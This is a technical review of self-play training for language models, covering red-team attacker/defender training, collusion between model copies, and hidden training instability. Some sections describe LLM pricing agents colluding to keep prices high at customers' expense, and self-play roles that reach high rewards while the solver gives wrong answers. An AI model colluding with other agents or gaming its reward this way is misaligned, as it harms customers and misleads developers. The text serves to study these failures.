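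These numbers come from a model that had not yet been trained with shared weights, so they don't show how the conflict develops during a run. In the matching-pennies example, the overlap changes sign as the players cycle, so the total effect can't be determined from one measurement. *Reflections and Fragments* includes a second measurement, with trained players in the two roles, and the conflict on harmful prompts was about half as large as in the first.

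The spillover is occasionally visible in the model's behaviour. In an earlier version of the Self-RedTeam paper, one of eight checkpoints began refusing to write prompts when it played the attacker. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a safety feature arising from shared parameters. But the checkpoint was no safer than the average of the eight, and an attacker that won't write prompts gives the defender less practice.

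### Separate adapters on a frozen base

*The Attacker in the Mirror* remedies this by freezing the base model and giving each role its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's behaviour. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest version adds about 250 million parameters. These adapters, called LoRA, normally change nothing at first, so both players begin as the same model and then receive separate updates. Each role still affects the prompts or answers that the other learns from, but it can no longer overwrite the other's parameters.

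La Malfa and colleagues tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each attack succeeded:

| Attacker | Defender | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Base model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Base model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The paper summarises the advantage as about 15% against the base model and about 10% in cross-play against Self-RedTeam's defenders. Both figures are percentage points, so the relative differences are much larger. The base-model results are the clearest evidence of stronger attackers, because the defender stays the same. In cross-play the attacker and the defender both change, so part of the gap may come from Self-RedTeam's weaker defenders.

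Besides separating the roles, the comparison also changes the number of trained parameters. Self-RedTeam updates every parameter, while the adapters train only a few percent as many. Training a single shared adapter in both roles would have been a useful control.

The results for the defenders depend on model size. The table counts which method did better on seven measures of refusing harmful requests:

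| Model size | Separate adapters better | Shared weights better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 14B | 2 | 5 | 0 |

A larger model may have more capacity to keep the roles separate, or a small adapter may restrict it too much. Three model sizes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the 14B result is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective adversarial training requires distinct policies.

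Freezing the base also helps small models keep their reasoning ability. Self-RedTeam lowered the 3B model's average on five reasoning and mathematics tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter version scored 73.8%. The smaller drop probably comes more from protecting the base model than from separating the roles.

The two teams also disagree about how well Self-RedTeam preserves helpfulness. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced the 7B model's compliance from 91.2% to 88.8%. Liu and colleagues report a rise from 94.8% to 96.0%. The teams must have run the test differently, because even the scores before training differ. Small gaps between the methods therefore deserve little weight.

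Separation didn't guarantee stable training either. Some adapter runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a long string of exclamation marks, and larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this.

### Attackers and defenders with their own models

Other systems train two full models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) contrasts Self-RedTeam with AdvGame, which updates separate attacker and defender models by comparing pairs of interactions, in the style of DPO. AdvGame isn't zero-sum, so its results can't isolate the effect of separate weights. MAGIC also updates all the parameters of two separate models, which La Malfa and colleagues describe as a way to reduce conflict between the updates.

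When the two roles are unequal, sharing weights doesn't stop one from getting too far ahead, because one job can be easier to learn than the other. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker fell steadily further behind the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker in stages before joint training begins to keep the defender's lead from growing too large.

OpenAI's GPT-Red offers the most direct evidence on whether players need a common origin. OpenAI trained this attacker through self-play with defenders and, as *Reflections and Fragments* notes, used it in the safety training of GPT-5.6. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that training was stable when the players started from different models. If so, a common origin isn't necessary for stability. OpenAI also reported more diverse attacks when it used several defenders. AlphaStar's agents similarly improved when they faced a wider range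 of opponents.

Players trained with separate weights have their own problems, including narrowing and forgetting, according to work on DACE published in November 2026. As with AlphaStar, a developer who wants a defender to remember earlier attacks has to keep training it against them, whether or not the roles share weights.

### Is sharing worth it?

The clearest advantage of sharing weights between the two roles is lower memory use. Self-RedTeam needed no more graphics memory than training the defender alone, though it took 44% to 48% longer because the model had to write new prompts. But separate adapters save almost as much memory, so memory is no longer a strong reason to make both roles update the same weights.

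Sharing might also help the roles learn from each other. That would fit the results at 14B, but the measured overlap was slightly negative, which suggests the opposite. The direct harm from conflict also looks too small, at least at the start of training, to explain why the adapter-trained attackers succeeded about twice as often against the base model.

Separate adapters seem better for small models, mainly because they preserve other abilities and produced stronger attackers. For larger models, the published comparisons give no good reason to avoid using a shared model for both roles. Either way, each role still needs to be tested against opponents from outside its own training run, since a shared model can stop changing merely because the updates from its two roles cancel.

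## Can copies of one model end up colluding?

Copies of one model can collude when both can raise their rewards together, but not in a preference game, where one copy gains only if the other loses. Even when they can, experiments haven't clearly shown that identical language models collude more than different ones. The worst failures of self-play look more like shared mistakes than collusion.

### Why the preference game leaves nothing to share

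The two copies' win rates always sum to one, so no arrangement between them can raise both. If both copies settled on lazy answers, each would still win half the time, and either could win more often by writing a good answer.

A flawed judge doesn't change this. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, both copies learn to pad their answers, and each still wins half the time. The user gets worse answers because the copies are competing on a bad criterion, not because they are colluding.

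A KL penalty can give two copies a common interest. Munos and colleagues keep their penalised game zero-sum by crediting each player with the other's penalty. If each copy's score is instead reduced only by its own penalty, both would do better by staying at the reference policy, since they would still draw and would incur no penalty. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, with an 80/10/10 reference and τ at 0.5, this would raise each copy's score by about 0.03. But either copy could then gain by playing more paper. In ordinary preference self-play, the other copy couldn't retaliate, because a policy can't make its answer depend on what its opponent did in earlier comparisons.

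### How one learner can teach itself to cooperate

Players that remember past rounds can keep cooperating. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a learner playing against itself can move from always defecting to cooperating.

In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the players were sellers in a market, cooperating would mean keeping prices high at the expense of customers, who aren't part of the game.

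The proof is about Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each round, the estimate for the action just taken moves a fraction α of the way toward

reward + γ · (highest estimate in the new situation)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Here the situation is the pair of moves in the previous round. One table chooses both players' moves, which is the simplest form of shared weights.

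The cooperative rule is called Pavlov. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects. A player who defects once against Pavlov gets 4 instead of 3. Both players then defect for one round, getting 1 instead of 3, and go back to cooperating. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

γ > (4 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1/2

The proof also requires the initial estimates to be optimistic, but only within certain ranges. With γ at 0.6, mutual defection forever is worth 2.5 to each player, mutual cooperation forever is worth 7.5, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 4.375. The initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be between 2.5 and 4.375. The initial estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 4.375 and 7.5, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

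Suppose the estimates after mutual defection start at 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, and those after mutual cooperation start at 6.5 and 6. Both players have just defected, α is 0.1 and neither player ever acts at random. The copies then go through three phases:

| Rounds | Both copies' moves | What changes in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | Defect | After mutual defection, the estimate for defecting falls from 5 to 3.97, below the 4 for cooperating |
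| 14–17 | Alternate, starting with cooperation | After mutual cooperation, the estimate for defecting falls from 6.5 to 5.96, below the 6 for cooperating |
| 18 onward | Cooperate | The estimate for continued cooperation rises toward 7.5 |

Self-play matters because the two copies always make the same move here. When one copy first tries cooperating, so does the other, and each gets 3. A player who tried it alone against a defector would get 0 and learn not to cooperate.

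Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperate most of the time, so a shared table probably isn't necessary for cooperation, even though the proof depends on having one.

The theorem also covers learners that sometimes act at random. If these random moves are rare enough and α is small enough, the copies very probably reach Pavlov or the alternating rule that comes before it. In simulations with 20% random moves, the copies never learned to cooperate. When a small neural network replaced the table, it also learned Pavlov, after initial training against a random opponent.

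Preference games can't meet the condition on γ. Two copies that make the same move always draw, so mutual cooperation can't give a higher reward than mutual defection.

### Do identical models keep prices higher?

Language models can also keep prices high without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions greatly affected how far prices rose above that level. The high prices were partly due to a concern about price wars.

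The models in these pricing experiments have fixed weights and adapt by reading a record of earlier rounds. The experiments therefore test whether a common origin encourages collusion, but not how self-play training would affect it.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using the cheapest models from four providers. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination of models. A collusion index of 0 means the sellers earn the competitive profit, and 1 means they earn the monopoly profit. The last column gives the average index of the single-model markets for the models in each mix.

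| Sellers | Collusion index | Same models, unmixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | |
| GPT only | −0.15 | |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |

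Identical sellers averaged 0.40 and mixed sellers 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT's average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price of 2.05, so it lost customers, and its low score isn't evidence that it competed hard. Without the markets that included GPT, the averages are 0.58 for identical sellers and 0.66 for mixed ones. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

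Two other experiments found that using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models choose how much of several products to make, and rated how far they divided the market between them on a scale from 0 to 4. Without rules against collusion, pairs of the same model averaged 2.98 and mixed pairs averaged 3.22.

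*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced one difference at a time between sellers based on the model DeepSeek-R1. Two identical sellers instructed to maximise long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one gave 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. The figure fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one seller had less data about past prices. So sharing goals and information mattered more than sharing weights. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three identical sellers, but only 3% above with five.

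Copies do have one advantage in colluding, since they tend to make the same choice without communicating. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies could cheat by leaving answers on a shared wiki. The collusion rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 56% with 128 because the copies chose similar page titles.

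In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse two sellers who rely on the same pretrained model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, which changes with retraining, and its outputs can follow that tendency closely or loosely. Cao and Hu find that if the outputs follow it too loosely, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Sharing a model is therefore not enough for collusion in this theory either.

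### Collusion or the same habit?

Copies of one model can keep prices high just because they share the same tendencies. In strategic collusion, a seller passes up a quick profit because its rivals would respond, as the Pavlov strategy does to a defection. High prices alone therefore don't show that the sellers are colluding strategically.

Lee's results show signs of shared habits. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only markets, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a well-run cartel would not choose a price that earned less than competition.

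The sellers also punished undercutting less than a cartel would. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. So prices may have stayed high mostly because the sellers stopped reacting to each other.

A developer can test for strategic collusion by making one copy deviate and watching how the others respond. Pairing the copies with new partners also helps, since *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites evidence that collusion between Q-learners is fragile when they meet new rivals, because their policies are fitted to the partners they trained with.

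### Negotiating with a copy

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained language models by self-play in a game where both players can gain. Two copies of GPT-3.5 exchange messages to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each copy has private values for the items, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

The same game can be cooperative or competitive, depending on the rewards. Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is the value of the player's own items and Y is the value of the other player's items. The game is fully cooperative when λ is 1, semi-competitive when it is 0 and zero-sum when it is −1. In each of up to ten rounds, the copies played 500 games, and the model then trained on the conversations that scored above average.

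| Game | Score before | Score after | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 15 |
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

In the zero-sum version, the copies' scores always average zero, so Liao and colleagues tested each round's model against GPT-4 and found no improvement. The copies got better at reaching agreements with each other, but this didn't carry over to other opponents.

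This fits the payoff argument, but the copies hadn't become skilled negotiators. They reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games before training, and in 96.4% of semi-competitive games and 91.0% of cooperative ones afterwards. In the semi-competitive game, the average score per agreement was about 6 both before and after training, so nearly all of the gain came from reaching agreements more often.

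These gains aren't collusion, because nobody outside the game loses. But some of the cooperative skill may depend on playing with a copy. After training, in 89.6% of cooperative games between copies, the players found a division that couldn't be improved for one without hurting the other. When the model played with humans, this happened in 38.0% of games. Human mistakes explain part of this gap.

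### A model that sets its own tasks

A more serious problem arises when copies can raise their rewards without doing anything useful. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse*, using one 4-billion-parameter model in two roles. The task-setter writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the solver predicts what the program will print.

A filter controls which tasks enter the training data. The strict version runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. Without the filter, any task in a readable format enters the data.

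The solver can be rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. For the self-agreement reward, the solver answers each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 answers that match it. If 12 answers are the same, each earns 0.75, even if they are wrong.

The task-setter earns more when the solver fails. An informed task-setter is scored against the program's real output, and an uninformed one against the output it claimed the program would produce.

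Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a control task that uses a tiny programming language with 15 operations. Programs in this language always output a single whole number, and the model did not see the language in pretraining. The table shows the share of test questions answered correctly. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the control task.

| Filter | Task-setter | Solver's reward | Coding | Control task |
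|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Informed | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Informed | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Uninformed | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| None | Informed | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| None | Uninformed | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| None | Informed | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| None | Uninformed | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model learned under every reward when the filter was used, but its coding ability almost disappeared under all of them without it. This collapse happened even though the two roles shared weights, started from the same model and had a KL penalty.

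The self-agreement runs come closest to collusion. Within about 200 training steps, the solver gave the same answer nearly every time, and that answer was nearly always wrong. The solver then earned close to the maximum reward of 1 for agreeing with itself, and an informed task-setter also earned close to 1 because the solver was wrong. If the solver had been right every time, it would have earned 1 and the task-setter 0. Both roles can therefore earn high rewards while the developer gets a solver that gives wrong answers.

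But the collapse can happen without a strategy, because giving the same answer every time is the easiest way for the solver to earn the self-agreement reward. Once all 16 answers match, they earn the same reward, so the reward no longer pushes the solver to change.

The runs that used the real output failed for a different reason. With an informed task-setter, the two roles' rewards always sum to one, so they can't both gain by colluding. Coding still collapsed without the filter because the task-setter wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how Python displays decimals, and the solver couldn't learn from answers that varied unpredictably. The control language doesn't allow such programs, and the runs that used the real output in that language stayed near their starting accuracy.

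Surprisingly, the self-agreement solver collapsed faster on coding when the task-setter was informed. Pu and colleagues explain that the informed task-setter writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily. The solver therefore reaches unanimous answers sooner, whether or not they are correct. The control task gives less support to the idea that an informed task-setter is harmful, because the run with the informed task-setter ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the uninformed one.

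A filter that lets some invalid programs through can fail, and the damage may not be obvious. When 5% of invalid programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. When 40% got through, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.004, but the average over a wider set of tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value.

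### When a model rewards its own majority answer

The self-agreement reward can fail even when no new tasks are set. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studied models that train on a fixed set of problems and receive a reward for matching their own majority answer. This training often helps at first, but the model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding cites experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems and failed with 512 or more.

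To explain this, suppose that each problem has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability p. With three sampled answers per problem, a standard update changes the log-odds of the first answer by an average amount proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when p is below 1/2, so the answers to each problem move toward the current majority answer. At p = 0.6, F is 0.048.

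The problems also share parameters, some of which push every problem toward the same answer. If p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, the problem's own updates add to a small shared push. Outside this range, the model is confident enough that the push fades.

The outcome depends on whether the model's confidence on each problem or the shared push grows faster. With N problems, each gets only a small share of the training, so the model's confidence on it grows at a rate proportional to 1/N. The shared parameters learn from every problem, so the shared push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With more problems, the push has longer to grow before the model is confident enough to resist it.

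In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² · G)

where λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model begins by giving one answer to each problem about 62% of the time, G is 0.51. With λ at 0.1, collapse begins at about 500 problems. Doubling λ lowers this to about 130.

Ding also tested a small language model. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was less useful for predicting which runs would fail, because it underestimated how often they collapsed.

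This is purely a shared error, since there is no second player to collude with. A pretrained model that is already confident may avoid the collapse, but it will also become more certain of any wrong answers it starts with.

### When the model also helps to judge

In Language Self-Play, a method from Kuba and colleagues, one model both writes instructions and answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers, and the instruction-writing role gets a higher reward when the scores are low. In some runs, play eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one particular reward model, the answering role learned to reply to most requests in Python, whether or not this was helpful.

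To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues had a frozen copy of the initial model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for quality, and added the rating to both roles' rewards. They found that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely". But the game is no longer zero-sum. If R is the reward model's score and Q the quality rating, the roles earn

answering role: R + Q

instruction-writer: −R + Q

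Together they earn 2Q, so both gain from anything that raises the rating. Much of the rating rewards clear instructions and well-organised answers, so easy questions could earn that part of it too. But the reward for low scores pushes the instruction-writer toward harder questions.

The published results show no sign of such collusion, but they are a weak test for it. The model's overall win rate against its initial version was 40.6% with the shared rating and 40.1% without it. Ties counted as neither wins nor losses. A more informative test would check whether the instructions became easier as the ratings rose.

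Using a copy of the model as a judge is also a problem because language-model judges tend to favour their own answers, sometimes even when their answer is wrong and another model's is right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms weakens this preference, so the preference depends partly on recognising a familiar style. But rewriting the other model's answer in the judge's style strengthens the judge's preference for its own wrong answers. Once the styles match, the judge seems to choose the answer it agrees with.

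In ordinary preference self-play, this bias can't help one copy against the other, because both answers come from the same model. But it can still reinforce mistakes. If the judge is another copy and shares the model's false belief, an answer that corrects the mistake may lose to one that repeats it, and training would then make the mistake more common. A judge without that belief, or a check against known correct answers, could catch the mistake. Changing the opponent would not help, because the error is in the judging.

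## When does a shared start only hide the instability?

A shared start hides instability when a developer measures a run only by comparing copies of the model with each other. The policy can then cycle, or remain easy to beat, while the training log shows no problem. Some of the tests that would expose this take little compute compared with training, but researchers have run few of them on language models.

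### Four ways to miss it

A policy's win rate against itself is always 50%, whether the policy is at the equilibrium, at any point of a cycle, or has collapsed into giving one answer to everything. A KL penalty doesn't change this, since each copy's penalty cancels the other's. When two players have separate weights and one pulls ahead, the developer notices because the win rate moves, but sharing weights removes that warning sign.

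Short runs with small steps hide a cycle because they cover only a small part of it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen team tested the optimistic rule) analyses three answers that beat each other in a circle by an adjustable margin. If a judge prefers each answer to the next 60% of the time, and the policy is updated by multiplicative weights with a step size η of 1, the paper's linear approximation implies that each update near the equilibrium turns the policy about 3.3 degrees around it. One lap therefore takes about 109 updates. A run of three updates covers only about ten degrees, and over that distance cycling looks like steady improvement.

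A run also can't react to answers it never draws. Nan and colleagues prove their worst-case result for INPO with a game in which answer 1 always beats answer 2, answer 2 always beats answer 3, and answers 1 and 3 tie. The initial model nearly always gives answer 2, and gives each of the others with probability exp(−1/(4τ)), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. If τ is 0.02, that probability is about 3.7 in a million. If the run draws 20,000 answers to make 10,000 comparisons, there is an 86% chance that all of them are answer 2. The model learns nothing from comparing answer 2 with itself, so the policy can stay where it is. The run then looks converged, even though an opponent who always gave answer 1 would win almost every game. If answer 3 beat answer 1 instead of tying with it, the preferences would form a cycle, but the policy couldn't start to follow it until the run drew answer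 1 or answer 3.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, work out how much rare answers matter when a developer samples N answers to one prompt, has a judge compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium of the resulting table. With enough samples, the best opponent's edge over 50% is at most

1.5 · ε · C

where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error and C works out to one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. Suppose that answer has a probability of 1%. To guarantee that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, the judge's error must be about 0.0003 and the developer needs about 3,500 samples. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases where no method can do better, apart from a constant factor. A language model's rarest answers are far less likely than 1%, so for practical purposes the guarantee covers only the answers it gives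 fairly often.

Finally, copies share blind spots. If a model misreads a certain kind of question, so does its opponent, and the judge has to choose between two answers with the same flaw. Training then rewards other differences between the answers, and the flaw stays. When each player writes a single answer, this is mostly the problem of undrawn answers again, because neither copy gives the answer that would beat the flawed one. The problem is worse in games with many moves, as the attack on KataGo showed. La Malfa and colleagues accept that sharing parameters makes red-team training more stable, but they argue that it also weakens the attacker. If so, part of that stability comes from having a weaker opponent.

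### Three checkpoints that go nowhere

Suppose a developer saves checkpoints A, B and C, in that order. B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 60% of the time.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the one before it sees B beat A in 60% of games and C beat B in 60%. On the Elo scale, each result is worth about 70 points, which would put C about 141 points above A and predict that C wins 69% of their games, but C wins only 40%. Each checkpoint averages 50% against the other two, so there has been no overall progress.

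Comparing every checkpoint with the initial one is misleading in a different way. The win rate rises from 50% to 60% and then drops to 40%, which looks like overfitting. The result of C against B helps distinguish overfitting from cycling. An overfitted C would normally lose to B as well, but here it wins.

### Separating the ranking from the circle

The split of a game into a transitive part, or ranking, and a cyclic part also works on a table of checkpoints. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the formula. Let M(i, j) be the win rate of checkpoint i against checkpoint j, minus one half, and let n be the number of checkpoints. Each checkpoint's rating is its average

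r(i) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(i, k)

and every entry of the table is then the sum of a ranking part and a cyclic part:

M(i, j) = [ r(i) − r(j) ] + c(i, j)

c(i, j) = (1/n) · Σₖ [ M(i, j) + M(j, k) + M(k, i) ]

The cyclic part for i and j is the sum of the advantages around every triangle that contains both, divided by the number of players. If ratings explain everything, each triangle sums to zero. In the example all three ratings are zero, and the cyclic part of B against A is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.1, which is B's entire advantage. The squared entries of the two parts add up to the same total as the squared original entries, so a developer can also report the cyclic share of that total as a percentage, which is 100% here.

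Liu and colleagues published win rates between the best checkpoints of repeated IPO, the two INPO runs and COMAL. Applying the formula to these four models gives a cyclic share of about 0.4%. The largest cyclic entry is 0.4 percentage points, well below the sampling noise, so the single ranking noted earlier describes the four models almost perfectly. These win rates don't measure cycling within any one run.

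A cyclic part above zero doesn't prove a circle exists. Suppose one score per checkpoint explains every win rate, with B beating A 73.1% of the time, C beating B 73.1% and C beating A 88.1%. The formula still finds a cyclic part of 2.7 percentage points, because win rates flatten out as they approach 100%. Using log-odds instead of win rates removes this cyclic part. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) explains that the split works for either measure, or for any other that changes sign when the players swap. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) warns that some existing methods can split a perfectly ranked game into only cyclic components. An actual circle in which every win rate is clearly above 50% is safer evidence.

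Rating curves can miss such cycles. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version beat Zen, another Go program, in every game, but Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three matches. Adding two numbers per program to describe the cyclic part of the results made all three predictions correct.

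### Tests that could find it

| Test | Failure it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Win matrix of all checkpoints | Cycling and forgetting | Judge calls, which grow with the square of the number of checkpoints |
| Opponent trained to beat the frozen policy | Exploitability, including by answers the copies rarely give | A training run for each checkpoint tested |
| Cross-play between seeds | Runs that haven't reached an equilibrium | A full run for each extra seed |
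| Cross-play between model families | Shared blind spots | Training or obtaining a second model |
| Nudging one of two separate copies | A balance that small differences destroy | Two models in memory |
| Sweeps of step size and KL strength | Stability that depends on the settings | A full run for each setting |
| Longer runs | Slow cycles and late decline | Training time |
| A judge not used in training | Exploiting the judge | A second set of verdicts |

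**Win matrices.** A 42-round run has 43 checkpoints, counting the initial model, so a full win matrix covers 903 pairs. Comparing each pair on 805 prompts in both orders takes about 1.45 million verdicts, though each checkpoint answers each prompt only once. Keeping every sixth round reduces this to 28 pairs and about 45,000 verdicts. The SPPO comparisons between checkpoints covered only three rounds. Apparently nobody has published a win matrix for a long run, or one broken down by prompt, which could reveal circles that averaging over prompts hides.

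Noise is the main difficulty. *ShuttleArena* (2026) compares checkpoints of agents that play simulated badminton. Even with 200 rallies per pair, its results are uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but the order is not perfectly regular. 43 checkpoints make 12,341 groups of three, and some groups of nearly equal checkpoints will form cycles by chance. A developer who finds a cycle should check it on new prompts. Saving checkpoints at even intervals also helps, because a cluster of near-duplicates shifts every checkpoint's average.

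A developer can measure exploitability most directly by freezing the policy and training a second model only to beat it. If that model wins 62% of the time, the policy's exploitability is at least 12 percentage points. A better opponent might win more often, so this is only a lower bound, and an opponent's failure to win proves very little. With KataGo, the first adversary failed against the patched program, but a second one succeeded.

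*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a result with the same ambiguity. It trained small networks against frozen checkpoints of Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. The networks won less against checkpoints that had trained for longer, down to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the later checkpoints may also have had weaknesses that small networks couldn't learn to exploit.

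For language models, the nearest published example comes from red-teaming. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training attackers against nine frozen models, then trying the attacks found on one model on the other eight. These attackers did well mainly against the model they had trained on, so a developer can't reuse one attacker to test every model. In preference self-play, researchers seem to have measured exploitability only in small games. Zhou and colleagues plot the duality gap, which is twice the best opponent's edge, for policies made of tables or small neural networks. Computing it exactly for a language model would require searching every possible policy. Nan and colleagues prove bounds on the same quantity but report benchmark scores for their language models.

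Two equilibrium policies of a preference game must draw with each other, since each wins at least half the time against any policy. So if two seeds of the same method finish training and one beats the other 60% of the time in cross-play, the loser is not at an equilibrium. A draw is less informative, because both runs might be at the same point of the same cycle. A KL penalty makes the test stricter. The penalised game has only one equilibrium, so runs that share a reference model should end up with the same policy.

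Nan and colleagues trained three seeds for each setting, which is unusual in this field, and reported each seed's scores against fixed opponents. At their default setting, INPO's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, varied by only about half a point across seeds. Equal results against a third model don't show that the seeds would draw with each other, and testing this would have required only some extra judge calls. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval already compare models from different families, but the opposing model isn't trained to exploit its opponent. La Malfa and colleagues' matches between separately trained attackers and defenders come closer to that test, though both sides start from the same base model.

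If the copies have separate weights, a developer can test for hidden instability by nudging one of them. With shared weights, any change would move both players. The developer trains one copy for a few steps on different samples, then trains both under the same rule and tracks the KL divergence between their answers. In a preference game with small steps, the difference between the copies should cycle, or shrink if the KL penalty is large enough. Rapid growth would suggest a repelling diagonal, where small differences between the copies push them further apart, as in the game of two drivers. Researchers have tried this in simulations of small games, but apparently not with language models.

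**Sweeps.** If a run is calm at one setting and falls apart at the next, the setting was keeping it calm, and the shared start was not enough. Chen and colleagues give the boundary for three answers in a circle. Let α be the weight of the current policy, as opposed to a fixed one, in the reference that anchors each update. Let λ be the share of comparison answers that come from the current policy, and a the judge's margin over 50%. A policy near the equilibrium oscillates without settling when

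α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

When α is 1, nothing anchors the policy to a fixed model, and the policy is unstable at any step size. With α at 0.9 and a 60% judge, oscillation begins when ηλ reaches about 7.5. Another theorem in the paper guarantees convergence from any starting point when ηλ is below about 1.15. Mixing in answers from a fixed source lowers λ, so it affects stability in the same way as taking smaller steps.

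Other simulations ran for 3,000 rounds on tables of preferences among four answers, built from human ratings of real model outputs. In the 118 tables with circular preferences, the swings grew on average with α and with ηλ. Some of these circular preferences arose because the method picked a quality, such as helpfulness, at random for each comparison. The simulations also adjust four probabilities directly, so they provide little evidence about how a neural network would behave.

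Nan and colleagues ran a sweep on a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows average win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The initial model scored 28.6%. Their own method, DENPO, adds exploration and a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

| Nominal step size η | KL strength τ | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
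| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

At the largest step size, INPO ended below the initial model on all four of the paper's measures in every run. So starting from one pretrained model and sharing weights doesn't keep training stable at every setting. The decline probably isn't cycling, because the training judge was a reward model that scores each answer separately, so its preferences can't be circular. The sweep doesn't show whether the step size or the penalty caused the decline, because only the first two rows change the step size alone.

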